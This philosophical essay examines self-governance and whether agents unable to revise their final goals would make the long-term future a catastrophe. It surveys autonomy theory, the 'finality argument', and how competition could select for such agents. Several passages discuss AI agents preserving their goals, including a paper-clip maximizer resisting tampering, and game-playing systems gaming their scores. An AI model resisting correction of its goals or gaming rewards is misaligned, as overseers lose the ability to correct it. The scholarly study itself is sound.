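# Would a future of contented agents that cannot revise their own goals be a catastrophe?

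## What is self-governance, and what kinds of agent would lack it?

Self-governance is an agent's capacity to examine and judge its own final goals, revise them accordingly, and act on the result. A final goal is something the agent wants for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. Most adult humans have this capacity to some degree, but an agent could be clever, busy and happy without it. For example, an agent that compiles a catalogue of the stars might build better telescopes when the old ones fall short, learn whatever physics it needs, and take pleasure in each new entry. It would still lack self-governance if it were unable to consider whether a star catalogue is worth spending its whole life on.

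Some scenarios for the far future contain a great many agents like this one, and perhaps no others. Such a future might be a catastrophe for two reasons, which are easy to confuse. One is that self-governance is good in itself, so a world without it lacks something valuable however cheerful its inhabitants are. The other is that agents find and correct their moral mistakes through self-governance, so a civilization without it would keep whatever errors it started with. An existential catastrophe is an event or process that destroys the long-term potential of Earth-originating intelligent life, or reduces it drastically and permanently. Extinction is the obvious example, but a civilization that lasted for billions of years could also suffer one if it permanently lost most of its potential.

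The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* traces the idea of self-government to politics. The ancient Greeks applied the word "autonomy" to city-states, and philosophers came to apply it widely to persons only in the European Enlightenment. Immanuel Kant used it to mean the power of a rational will to give itself the moral law. Most recent work instead concerns personal autonomy, which can cover any part of a life, from religion to smoking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) reports four senses of the word listed by the philosopher Joel Feinberg: the capacity to govern oneself, the actual condition of doing so, a personal ideal, and a set of rights. Self-governance is the capacity, and autonomy is the condition of living a life that the capacity actually directs. Some philosophers hold that a life counts as autonomous only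 if it also has the right kind of history or stands in the right relations to other people.

### Four abilities

Self-governance requires four abilities, and an agent can have some without the others. The agent must be able to represent its goals, which means thinking about its own wants as well as the things it wants. The cataloguer may think about stars all day without once thinking about its wish to catalogue them. The agent must also be able to judge whether its goals are worth having, to revise them so that a goal it rejects weakens or disappears, and to act on the revised goals. Gerald Dworkin's definition of autonomy is similar. *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy* (Knutzen 2020) quotes it as a capacity to reflect critically on one's preferences and to accept them or "attempt to change these" in light of higher-order values. Dworkin's definition requires slightly less, since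 an attempt to change a preference may fail.

Judging a desire and revising it are separate abilities, as two imaginary heroin addicts in Weimer's *Beyond History* (2009) show. The first, Alice, comes from the philosopher Alfred Mele. She is an addiction specialist who makes herself an addict to study the experience from the inside. Later she concludes that the experiment is too dangerous and that she ought to get rid of her desire for heroin, but she cannot. Weimer's own example is a woman with exceptional willpower and access to a good rehabilitation programme. She could shed the desire if she judged that she should, but the drug has destroyed her ability to think the matter through, so she never forms that judgement. Weimer concludes that she is just as stuck as Alice.

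The ability to act on a revision is easy to overlook because agents with the other abilities often have it too. But a conscript who loses faith in a war has revised his goals, and he still can't act on the revision if guards force him to the front.

A self-governing agent need not ever change its goals. When Martin Luther told the Diet of Worms that he could do no other, his inability to give up his convictions did not show that they weren't his own. But suppose, as Weimer does, that on the evening before, someone had shown Luther reliable evidence that a rebellious translator had inserted the crucial passages of the Bible a generation earlier. If Luther could not even have weighed that evidence, we would begin to doubt that he was in charge of his convictions. Weimer builds here on a proposal by Richard Arneson, who requires that an agent decide on its plan of life through critical reflection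 and stay disposed to review the plan if disturbing evidence turns up, even if none ever does. That lasting disposition seems the right test for the cataloguer too, which fails it because no discovery, however disturbing, would lead it to review its goals.

### Frankfurt's wanton

Much of the modern discussion goes back to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. Frankfurt thought that the structure of the will separates persons from other creatures, and he rejected the usual answer, reason. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke. A second-order desire is a desire to have or be rid of another desire, as when a smoker wishes she did not want cigarettes.

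Course notes on the paper from Pomona College also distinguish second-order desires from second-order volitions, and the argument depends on this distinction. "Second-order volition" is Frankfurt's term for wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. A doctor might want to feel an addict's craving in order to understand his patients, without wanting the craving to make him take the drug, so he has a second-order desire but not a second-order volition. Frankfurt held that having second-order volitions is essential to being a person.

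Harry Frankfurt called a creature that has first-order desires but no second-order volitions a wanton. On his account, all non-human animals, small children and some adults are wantons. A wanton in this sense can be sober and can reason about how to get what it wants. Its desires can conflict, but it has no preference about which of them should move it to act.

Frankfurt illustrated the difference with drug addicts. The unwilling addict hates his craving, wants to resist it, and takes the drug against his will. The wanton addict has the same craving but never considers whether he wants to have it. The willing addict is delighted with his condition. Frankfurt denied that this addict's will is free, because his craving would move him whatever he thought of it. Yet Frankfurt also held that the willing addict takes the drug freely and of his own free will, because he wants this craving to move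 him.

The willing addict matters more than the wanton for the question about the future, because a contented agent need not be a wanton. The cataloguer's makers, or its evolution, could have given it a standing approval of its own love of catalogues. In his lectures *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right* (2005), Frankfurt allows that higher-order responses like this one may be neither especially thoughtful nor entirely overt. So the cataloguer could pass his test for being a person and still be no more able to change than before.

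### Theories of autonomy

Frankfurt's account is the best-known endorsement theory. These theories say that an agent governs itself when its motives agree with its own point of view on them, but they disagree about what makes up that point of view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) lists higher-order desires, judgements about what is worth doing, long-term plans, and the stable pattern of what a person cares about. On a strict version, it doesn't matter where these attitudes came from or whether they are accurate, so an addict who has no objection to his addiction is autonomous, and so is a cataloguer that approves of cataloguing.

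The standard objection is that the theory leads to a regress. Manipulation or oppression can produce second-order desires as well as first-order ones, so it is unclear why second-order desires should have more authority. If a second-order desire needs a third-order desire to certify it, the third-order desire needs a fourth, and so on. Frankfurt replies that the regress stops when a person is wholehearted, meaning that no higher-order desire opposes the motive he acts on. He then has no reason to appeal to a further desire. Other philosophers stop the regress by placing conditions on the reflection itself, for instance that it be free of distorting influences. Wholeheartedness does end the regress, but a designer could produce it just by leaving out every contrary desire, and it is hard to believe that leaving things out of a mind could be enough to make it govern itself.

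Theories of responsiveness to reasons require more. The agent's motives, or the processes that produce them, must respond to a sufficiently wide range of the reasons that really bear on what it does. If there is good reason to spend part of a life on something other than stars, a cataloguer that cannot see it fails this requirement. A related view requires responsiveness to reasoning: the agent must be able to evaluate its motives by the rest of what it believes and wants, and adjust them, even if it reaches false conclusions. Knutzen argues for taking the stronger requirement, responsiveness to reasons, seriously because theories of autonomy without it treat facts and values differently for no good reason. Many philosophers have avoided it because it seems to invite paternalism, since anyone who claims to know the genuine values can then declare other people's choices less than autonomous.

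The choice between these theories affects one of the two reasons for alarm more than the other. If self-governance includes sensitivity to genuine reasons, including moral ones, a self-governing agent can notice some of its moral mistakes. If endorsement is enough, a self-governing agent could be insensitive to moral reasons, so the claim that self-governance corrects errors needs a separate argument.

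Historical theories add a condition about the agent's past. *Against Willing Servitude* (Bales 2024) retells their most famous example, which comes from Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Ann is an industrious graduate student. Beth is not, though she is thriving in her own way. The dean cannot tolerate this, so he hypnotises Beth and turns her into Ann's psychological twin in every respect that matters. Ann still seems autonomous but Beth does not, and since their minds now match, the difference must lie in how they came to be that way. Mele proposes that a value is not authentically the agent's if it arrived by bypassing her control over her mental life and she is now practically unable to shed it.

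Frankfurt rejects the whole approach. He says in the lectures that a person's current effort to define and manage himself is what matters, however he came to be who he is. David Shoemaker replies instead that Beth must lack something in the present after all, because implanted values are closed to criticism. Weimer answers that the manipulator can leave the victim's powers of reflection alone and need only make the new values so central that she judges the rest of her life by them and seldom questions the values themselves.

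Weimer's answer seems right. The four abilities describe a mind as it is now, so Beth has whichever of them Ann has. If Beth has lost something, it must be autonomy and not the capacity. An agent that began with its goals already in place is a harder case than Beth, because it had no earlier control over its mind for anyone to bypass.

Relational theories hold that autonomy depends partly on a person's relations with other people. Joseph Raz observed that coercion and manipulation subject one person's will to another's, and concluded that autonomy is partly a matter of proper relations between persons. Bales agrees, arguing that no adequate account of what is wrong with slavery, controlling relationships or abusive employment can leave out the person in control. Other relational theorists stress self-respect and self-trust, which bad treatment can stop a person from developing. But someone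 may freely and rationally choose to live under another's command, as a nun does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that a theory that denies her autonomy on that ground reserves the word for ways of life the theorist finds acceptable.

Relational theories also fit a future of willing servants better than one of agents whose goals emerged from blind competition. A willing servant is a being that was built to want to serve others and is happy to do so, so it has a definite relation to its makers. Agents shaped by competition may have no master, and perhaps nobody took from them whatever they lack.

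### Five agents compared

Several kinds of agent fall short of self-governance, each in a different way. A hard-wired optimizer, such as the star-cataloguer, chooses its means flexibly but cannot, or never will, change its final goal. A specialized subsystem, such as a module that only schedules telescope time, does a single task inside a larger system and has no view of its own life or aims as a whole.

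| Agent | Represents its goals | Judges them | Revises them | Acts on the revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanton | Possibly | No | No | No |
| Hard-wired optimizer | Usually | Its means, not its final goal | No | No |
| Specialized subsystem | No | No | No | No |
| Willing servant | Yes | Depends on its design | Depends on its design | Depends on its design |
| Reflective agent with goals locked from outside | Yes | Yes | No | No |

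An agent that cannot revise its goals cannot act on revised ones. The wanton's desires may change through age or habit, but never because it has judged them. The hard-wired optimizer constantly judges its plans and drops one as soon as a better one appears, but it judges them all by a final goal that it never questions. Whether such an agent could ever have a reason to change its final goal is a separate dispute.

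Willing servants are hard to classify because their definition specifies what they want but not what they can do. Bales imagines servants about as sophisticated as humans, with no desires unrelated to their service, who could leave at any time but never will. One such servant might be unable to doubt its purpose, while another might have all four abilities and decide, on reflection, to stay.

The reflective agent with locked goals resembles Alice, except that an outside mechanism takes the place of her addiction. It can see that a goal is bad, but the mechanism restores the goal whenever it begins to weaken. Removing the mechanism would give this agent self-governance immediately, but it would not do the same for the optimizer, which has no capacity to evaluate its goals.

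The entries simplify real minds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats personal autonomy as a matter of degree, and a person may govern most of her life but be unable to resist cigarettes.

### Consciousness, intelligence and independence

Self-governance is distinct from consciousness and feeling. Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, describes Artemis, an agent who might be an alien or a robot. She reflects rationally on what to do, forms reasonably accurate value judgements, acts on them, and has never been manipulated. Mogensen argues that she would therefore be autonomous even if she never felt joy, sorrow or pain. He leaves open whether she would have to be conscious. He also imagines an animal fixed to the sea-bed whose whole mental life is one low, muffled tone. This animal would be conscious but would not govern itself.

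Intelligence is also different from self-governance. When Frankfurt tries to swat an insect, it darts to a spot that is harder to reach and keeps adjusting its escape as circumstances change. He calls this intelligent behaviour, though the insect does not deliberate. The cataloguer is a far more capable example of the same thing, and might be better at physics than any human. Frankfurt goes further and denies that unreflective creatures have goals at all. He imagines a father seized by a sudden impulse to kill the son he loves. The desire is real, but the father rejects it, so killing the boy is not one of his goals and he has no reason to shoot. In this strict sense, a goal is a desire that one has accepted. In the looser and more common sense, a final goal is whatever an agent wants for its own sake, and the cataloguer has one.

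Self-governance is also different from freedom from supervision. The cataloguer could work unsupervised for a thousand years and still be unable to question the work. The nun takes orders every day, but she has all four abilities if she has thought about her vow, could come to reject it, and could then leave.

Feeling and self-governance are separable, so a future could lose either one and keep the other. In a future without consciousness, nobody would be there to enjoy it, and an unhappy future would be obviously bad. To set both worries aside, we will assume from here on that the agents are conscious and happy. Frankfurt thinks that the habit of standing back from oneself leaves people ambivalent and dissatisfied, so agents without it might well be more cheerful than we are. Happiness is harder to assume for a reflective agent whose goals someone else has locked. If that agent approves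 of its goals, it may never notice that they are locked. But if it judges them worthless, it has an obvious reason to be miserable, and its happiness must come from something else, perhaps a sunny temperament.

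## Could an agent with a fixed final goal ever have reason to change it?

A hard-wired optimizer may be unable to change its final goal, or able to but never do so. One star-cataloguer might have no access to the part of its mind that holds its goal, so it couldn't change the goal even if it wanted to. Another might be able to rewrite its whole mind but never have a motive to change its goal. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, make finer distinctions: an intelligent agent might be unable to reflect on its goals, might be able to but never do so, might reflect on them but never revise them, or might revise them but not act on the result.

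An agent's inability to change its final goal is easy to explain, since a designer or a selection process can leave that ability out. It is harder to see why an agent that has the ability would never use it. People give up careers, causes and religions, and we don't usually think them less intelligent for it.

### The finality argument

Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, gives the name "finality argument" to a line of reasoning that he finds in many writers on the long-term future of artificial intelligence. It has four steps:

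1. A rational agent judges every option by how well it serves the agent's present final goal.
2. Changing that goal is one of the options.
3. An agent that changes its final goal will stop working for the old one, and so will probably achieve less of it.
4. Judged by the present goal, then, changing is worse than keeping, and the agent will not change.

Suppose the cataloguer expects to record ten billion stars if it carries on, and one billion if it takes up music next century. It may foresee that as a musician it would be perfectly satisfied with the smaller number, and even that it would enjoy music more. Neither fact affects its choice, because it judges both futures by how many stars it records.

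Totschnig also gives a shorter form of the argument. Only a higher-ranking goal could justify changing a goal, and by definition no goal ranks above the final one.

The best-known version of the argument is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) calls the protection of one's final goals "goal-content integrity". An agent is more likely to serve its present goals in the future if it still has them then, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to them. Bostrom thinks this reason is in a sense more basic than the reason to survive, because a software agent that can copy itself need not care about any particular body as long as something with the same goals carries on.

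Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the claim that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so a highly intelligent agent might want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay.

Bostrom allows four kinds of exception to goal-content integrity. An agent might change its goals to make a good impression. For example, if suppliers will only sell telescope parts to agents that value honesty for its own sake, an agent that needs the parts has a reason to start valuing it. An agent might also change its goals to satisfy or frustrate others' preferences about them. It might delete part of a goal if that part is not likely enough to matter to justify the resources needed to store it. Or it might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent motivated by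 compassion.

Gallow gives a neater example in *Instrumental Divergence*. An agent wants only to press the left of two buttons as many times as possible. Pressing the left button will make it want only to press the right one as many times as possible, and pressing the right button will switch its desire back to the left. Here, changing its goal is the agent's best way to achieve its original goal.

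In most of these cases the agent still judges the change by its old goal. The cataloguer that makes itself honest to get telescope parts has found nothing wrong with cataloguing. The wish to become compassionate is more like self-governance and resembles the second-order desires that Frankfurt described. But a defender of the finality argument can reply that this wish was the agent's real final goal all along, and that the agent will never reconsider it.

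### How strong is the reason to keep a goal?

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that a rational agent doesn't have to protect its goals, because instrumental rationality only requires it to take the means to goals it has. In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a certain button on the first day, she will lose this goal before the second. She paints all day and doesn't press the button. On the second day she ignores the wall, but she no longer wants it blue, so she isn't neglecting any goal she has. On their view, Marian is not irrational at any point.

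The natural reply is that Marian goes wrong when she decides not to press the button. At that moment she wants a blue wall, knows she won't get one unless she keeps wanting one, and passes up a means she needs. Southan, Ward and Semler answer that nobody can fail at a goal by abandoning it while they still have it, because the failure comes only later. But the complaint was that Marian neglected a necessary means, and she did that on the first day. The reply seems right for any agent that cares now about how the future turns out.

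Participants in an online discussion of the timing paper traced the dispute to how an agent scores the future. Let *V*₀ be an agent's current goal, *V*ₜ its goal at a later time *t*, and *s*ₜ the state of the world at that time. An agent that maximizes the expected sum of *V*₀(*s*ₜ) judges every future by its current goal, so it has a reason to protect that goal. An agent that maximizes the expected sum of *V*ₜ(*s*ₜ) judges each moment by the goal it will have then, so it would like to give itself goals that are very easy to achieve. A person thinking over her life does not closely resemble either agent.

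In the same discussion, Southan concedes that the argument is meant only to show that dropping a goal is not instrumentally irrational, not to predict that any agent will drop one. This matters more for the cataloguer, because being permitted to drop a goal does not give an agent a reason to do so. Even if Marian did nothing wrong, the cataloguer still has no motive to stop.

Gallow uses decision theory to test whether an agent would preserve its goals. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Sia can keep her desires and then choose between two prizes, *a* and *b*, or she can change them, after which she will certainly choose *a*. If she cares only about the prizes, keeping her desires is never worse, because she can still choose *a* and can also choose *b* if she prefers it. If she also cares whether her desires change, she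 has to compare *a* with new desires against the better of *a* and *b* with her old desires. The better of two randomly valued outcomes usually beats a third, so she is more likely than not to keep her desires. If the values she assigns to the three outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, the chance is two in three.

Gallow concludes that goal preservation is the most plausible item on Bostrom's list of things that almost any agent would pursue. He finds no comparable bias towards survival or gathering resources. But a two-in-three chance in a simple example is much weaker than the finality argument's conclusion that an agent would never have reason to change its final goal.

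Other critics point out that agents usually have several final goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes what would help an agent achieve a goal from what the agent will pursue. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) applies the point to survival, which may serve one of an agent's final goals without serving the whole set.

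These two papers are about power and survival, but their reasoning also applies to changing goals. A cataloguer that also wanted friends might decide to weaken its love of catalogues because it never leaves the telescope to meet anyone. It would then be changing a final goal for a reason. The defender can apply the finality argument to the whole set of goals, but the argument is then much less tidy, because the agent has to decide how much each goal matters before it can tell whether a change is a loss. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. The argument holds up fairly well against these criticisms for an agent with a single, sharply defined goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) still accepts that an instrumentally rational paper-clip maximizer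 would by default want to stop anyone tampering with its goal.

### Goals and the picture of the world

Totschnig objects instead that the finality argument treats what an agent wants as entirely separate from what it believes. He thinks that a goal depends on the agent's picture of the world for both its meaning and its validity. He admits that two familiar objections are inconclusive. The first is that humans change their ultimate goals, but his opponents can reply that human minds are a muddle of instincts and social influences, and that humans never had a truly final goal to change. The second is that clinging to an absurd goal looks unintelligent, but they can reply that anyone who thinks so is projecting human sensibilities onto other minds.

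His argument about meaning starts from a question that the philosopher Steve Petersen raised about Bostrom's most famous example, a superintelligent machine that turns the whole universe into paper clips. Petersen asked whether an object counts as a paper clip if the machine has used up all the paper and all the people who might have clipped it. A machine that decides it does not will stop long before it converts the universe.

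Petersen suspected that a designer might avoid the problem by specifying the alloy, shape and size and leaving out the purpose. Totschnig replies that technical terms depend on theories too. Physicists define the metre as the distance light travels in a vacuum in a certain fraction of a second, so the definition is only as good as their understanding of light, vacuums and seconds. If the theory turns out to be confused, the agent has to reinterpret the goal or abandon it as meaningless.

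He compares this with receiving an old instruction about phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning things released. If we read the instruction as the people who wrote it understood it, we cannot carry it out. We could instead ask what they would have wanted if they had known modern chemistry, but that means reconstructing wishes they never had. Either way, the result would differ from what they had in mind. Bostrom partly recognizes the problem, noting that an agent whose basic picture of the world changes may have to translate its goal into the new terms.

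Totschnig concludes that an agent that interprets the wording of its goal for itself is in effect deciding its own goal, even if the wording stays the same.

Reinterpreting a goal often doesn't count as revising it. Suppose the cataloguer discovers that some of its entries are quasars, which look like stars through an ordinary telescope but are the bright centres of distant galaxies, and it strikes them out. Its behaviour has changed, perhaps a great deal, but it was only trying to be faithful to the goal it had, and it never asked whether stars are worth cataloguing.

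The phlogiston case is harder because nothing in the old goal settles what should replace it. The agent might pick the replacement nearest to the old wording, or the simplest one to pursue, without judging the goal at all. But it might also ask what the point of the goal had been, and then it has begun to evaluate the goal in the way that self-governance requires. So a change in its picture of the world can force an agent to choose a new goal without making it choose reflectively. Totschnig's argument does show that a fixed goal is less stable than it sounds, which is a problem for anyone hoping to make a civilization's values permanent by writing them down.

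### Whether the agent must care about reasons

Totschnig considers his argument about validity decisive. He argues that a mind with a general understanding of the world would understand what goals are. It would know that a goal gets its authority from some value or principle it is supposed to further, and is moot without one. It would therefore pursue a goal its makers gave it only if that goal seemed valid in light of values it recognized. Which values those would be depends on where values come from. Totschnig considers four possible sources: the objective world, reason itself, the agent's evolution, and its own subjective will. He thinks we should expect the agent to change its original goal whichever of these is correct.

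But if Totschnig assumes that every goal needs a higher value behind it, he assumes either that there are no final goals in his opponents' sense or that the "value" is what they call the final goal.

An agent could also understand that its goal lacks justification without caring. Dung makes this point in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* against Müller and Cannon, who argue that an intelligence more general than ours should be able to question its goals as we do. Dung agrees that it probably could, and it might even write excellent papers on ethics. But if it only wants paper clips, it has no motive to change its goals to fit the conclusions of those papers.

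Dung discusses an argument by the mathematician Olle Häggström that moral knowledge would give an agent a motive to change its final goal. If there are moral truths that we can know, a superintelligence would know them, and if moral judgements necessarily motivate, it would be moved to act on them. Both main assumptions have support among specialists in the foundations of ethics. In a 2020 survey, about 65 per cent of them accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths, and 41 per cent towards the view that moral judgements motivate. Dung answers that the second view is about what counts as a moral judgement. If a machine tells us that killing is wrong and goes on killing, someone who holds this view will conclude that the machine never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but this does not change what the machine does.

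But Müller and Cannon have a fair complaint. The only general intelligences we know sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly, so anyone who thinks a more capable one wouldn't needs to argue for that. Dung offers some evidence from machine learning, where engineers can train a system to excel at almost any target they choose. Some game-playing systems have learned to move in circles forever because it earned them points. He leaves open whether engineers could choose the target as freely when training a system for wide-ranging, real-world competence. His examples support the possibility of a brilliant agent that never questions its goal, but they are little evidence of how common such agents would be.

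The answer depends partly on what counts as a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* contrasts desire-based theories, on which even a madman ought to intend what serves his desires, with value-based theories, on which he presumably ought not. The cataloguer may have an excellent reason to do something else with its life if reasons come from value, even if that reason doesn't move it, but it has no such reason if they come from desire. Bostrom avoids the issue by speaking of intelligence instead of rationality. He borrows from Derek Parfit the case of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Such a man may be irrational, but he could still be extremely good at planning.

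### Dennis's reply

Computer scientist Louise Dennis's commentary on Totschnig's paper, *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (2020), agrees that the finality argument fails, but for a more mundane reason. The argument assumes that the agent can predict the effects of its actions perfectly, which would require a model as complex as reality. An agent that would never knowingly change its goal might still do so by accident. Real systems also take shortcuts. They may settle for an action that is good enough, or prefer a safe option to a risky one with a higher expected score, and a system that reasons in these ways might sometimes change its goal deliberately.

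An accidental change of goal does not make an agent more self-governing. If a botched upgrade turns the cataloguer into a musician, it has reflected no more than a wanton whose tastes change with age. It still cannot tell whether its new goal is better or worse than the old one.

Dennis also doubts that an agent needs to change its goal to be fully autonomous. She imagines a machine that ranks serving humanity above making paper clips, so it makes something else once there are enough paper clips. Totschnig would object that the top goal is still fixed. Dennis replies that many people would still call the machine fully autonomous, and would not obviously be wrong.

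Whether they would be wrong depends on the top goal. If it is a specific recipe for human welfare, the machine can question everything except that recipe, which is what most needs questioning. But if the top goal is to do whatever is most worth doing, the agent always has reason to ask what that is and to drop any project that falls short. Its final goal never changes, yet it could have all four abilities with respect to every specific goal it pursues. The finality argument is therefore a problem for self-governance only when the fixed goal is narrow.

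### Deliberating about ends

Philosophers were debating whether anyone can reason about ends long before AI existed. Aristotle said that we deliberate about what contributes to our ends and not about the ends themselves. A doctor, for example, does not deliberate about whether to heal. David Hume thought that reason alone cannot move us to act, which makes it hard to see how reason could give us new ends. Today many philosophers reject the view that practical reasoning concerns only means. *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* attributes to Aurel Kolnai and Bernard Williams the opposite view, that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends.

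Henry Richardson argues in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994) that we often deliberate by specifying an end. Someone who wants to be a good parent doesn't yet know what to do. She makes the end more definite by adding details about what she will do, when, and for whom. She chooses among the possible versions by how well they fit with the other things she cares about. Meeting the more definite end still counts as meeting the original one, but she could not have deduced the more definite end from the original. The cataloguer needs this kind of reasoning when its old concepts no longer work. It works best for an agent with several vague ends, because the agent can judge each version of one end by how well it fits with the others.

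David Schmidtz, in *Choosing Ends* (1994), describes a way to acquire a final end for a reason. Some of our ends are to acquire other ends, and he calls these maieutic, after the Greek word for midwifery. For example, a school-leaver who wants to find a career to devote herself to may achieve this by coming to care about medicine for its own sake. Her earlier end gave her a reason to acquire the new final end, which did not defeat the earlier one. Step three of the finality argument fails in such cases. But the cataloguer already has something to devote itself to, so it doesn't need to look for anything else.

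Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) goes furthest in challenging the finality argument. Callard discusses a student who takes a music class because she wants to learn to love classical music. If this new value follows from what the student already values, it doesn't seem really new, and if it doesn't follow, she seems to have no reason to acquire it. Callard answers that the student acts on a "proleptic reason". The student partly grasps the value of music, knows that her grasp is partial, and tries to see more. She judges her progress by the standard she is trying to reach. If Callard is right, people do not judge every option by their current goals, so step one of the finality argument is false of them.

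None of these accounts gives the cataloguer a reason to change its goal. That goal is definite enough to need little specifying, and the cataloguer is not looking for a purpose and does not suspect that there is a value it fails to grasp. But the accounts do show that a rational agent need not be built like the cataloguer. A mind with vague, plural and incomplete concerns can revise its ends for good reasons, so the "messiness" that Totschnig's opponents see as a flaw in human beings may be part of what makes self-governance possible.

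### Two agents that look alike

The cataloguer that could rewrite itself and the one that could not may behave identically for as long as anyone watches them. Both build telescopes, both are happy, and neither takes up music. They still differ in which of the four abilities they lack. The first can represent its goal and has the technical means to change it, but it can judge the goal only by the goal itself, so it cannot use those means to revise the goal in the sense that matters here. The second may not know that it has a goal, in which case it lacks all four abilities.

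The two cataloguers would respond differently to a bargain. If someone offered to have others record twenty billion stars in return for the first cataloguer giving up astronomy, it might well accept and rewrite itself at once. The second would have to refuse, or would not understand the offer. But neither would change in response to an argument that star catalogues are not worth a whole life.

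## How might competition remove the capacity for self-governance?

Agents like the two star-cataloguers could become common without anyone designing them. If some agents question their goals less than others, and therefore work harder or leave more copies of themselves, they will come to outnumber the rest. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition pushes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. His main historical example is farming. The same area of land feeds more farmers than hunter-gatherers, so farmers tended to win fights over land, and hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming themselves. Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than the people they displaced, but nobody could choose between the two ways of life for humanity as a whole.

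### The mindless outsourcers

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, describes how competition could take minds apart. His scenario begins with uploading, in which scientists freeze and slice a brain, scan the slices, and run a detailed software model of the brain on a computer. An upload can copy itself almost instantly, and some make many copies.

Meanwhile, researchers learn to isolate mental abilities as modules and connect them to modules from other minds. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners and so earn more, which puts pressure on the others to conform. Uploads then start to buy abilities they used to have. An upload that needs arithmetic only for its accounts rents an arithmetic module when the accounts are due, and it hires a language module to put its thoughts into words. Eventually it wonders why it should run its own life when a certified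 "executive-module" could scan its goals and manage its assets to fulfil them. Some uploads would rather do all this themselves, but they are less efficient, so over time the others outcompete them.

Bostrom says this could happen if the hobbyists lose their resources and die out, or if they survive but become an ever smaller share of the population. He thinks the second outcome would also be a disaster, because their competitors would use up space, sunlight and matter that the hobbyists could have put to better use.

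He does not claim that this will happen. Modules might have to be tailored so closely to one another that minds of roughly human size remain the most efficient. But he sees no compelling reason to be confident of that, because human-like minds may be the best design only for brains made of neurons, which cannot copy their parts or exchange large amounts of data with other brains.

Bostrom worries about the loss of consciousness in this scenario, however rich the final society might be. In a companion scenario, the workers remain conscious but their lives are non-stop drudgery. Neither scenario is about happy agents that cannot revise their goals, and the executive-module does not produce such agents by itself. It takes over the choice of means, but its owner can still ask whether the goals are any good, and might have more time to ask if the module is competent. Self-governance disappears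 only if something also pressures the owner to stop asking. Whether a collection of hired modules could govern itself as a whole is a separate question.

### What reflection costs a competitor

One pressure is that agents earn nothing while they wonder whether their work is worth doing. The lost income hardly matters to the rich, but Bostrom expects uploads to multiply until the average income is close to subsistence, unless something limits copying. Saving even a little of that time could then determine which agents can afford to keep existing.

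However, copying also reduces the time that reflection takes per copy. An upload could spend a year examining its goals and then make a million copies of itself, which works out to about half a minute of reflection per copy. The need to save time therefore gives the founder of a lineage little reason not to reflect, although it does give most copies a reason.

Reflection also makes an agent less predictable to its partners. Anyone who hires the cataloguer for a thousand-year survey can be sure it will still want to survey in the last year, whereas a reflective agent might take up music instead. Bostrom suggests that advanced agents might commit themselves permanently to an alliance, perhaps through mind scans and technology that controls their motives. In a war, coalitions would have good reason to prefer members who could do this. An agent that wanted to stay free to reconsider its loyalties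 might have to accept worse terms.

But agents can commit to a course of action without fixing their goals. Assadi discusses treaties that require each side to deposit money it would lose by cheating, and robots that two rivals build together to enforce an agreement. An agent bound in these ways can still think whatever it likes. Partners would have more reason to insist on fixed goals where they cannot easily observe what an agent does.

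Finally, reflection may turn an agent away from work or reproduction. Bostrom points out that a man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate all the sperm he could to sperm banks, which few men do. He also cites a study in which women with a university education had 35 per cent lower reproductive fitness than women with less than seven years of schooling. This is at most a hint, because being educated is different from examining one's goals and the two groups differ in many other ways.

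The argument does not depend on that figure. Suppose a lineage already has the goal that does best in competition, which might be to work and copy itself as much as possible. Any change of goal will make it less competitive. If the lineage loses only 1 per cent of its members to reflection in each round of copying, then after 1,000 rounds it will be about 23,000 times smaller than an otherwise identical lineage that never reflects.

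This is probably the most serious of the three costs, and it could occur even if competition destroyed no particular ability. Selection would not eliminate a cataloguer that could rewrite its own mind but never took up music.

None of this guarantees that the surviving agents will be contented; this remains an assumption. Assadi lists greater joy in work among the traits that competition might favour in digital minds, but he also lists greater fear of underperforming.

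### Emulations chosen for diligence

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) describes in much more detail an economy of uploads, which he calls "ems", short for brain emulations. He expects employers to copy the most productive ems again and again, with most wages going to the copies of about 1,000 humans. He calls all the copies of one person a "clan". Competition would push almost all wages down to within about a factor of four of the cost of running an em. The typical em would be a workaholic, perhaps working 12 hours a day, and more conscientious and agreeable than most people are now. Most ems would be temporary copies. Those that last no longer than a working day, called "spurs", would do a task, often about an hour long, and then retire or end.

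Hanson doesn't predict that ems will lose the capacity for self-governance. They keep recognizably human minds, because he assumes nobody will understand brains well enough to reorganize them usefully beyond a limited set of tweaks. But a spur with an hour to live can do very little about its doubts. It may decide the work is pointless, but then it ends, and the next spur starts from a saved copy that never had the thought. Every copy could have all four abilities without affecting what the clan does.

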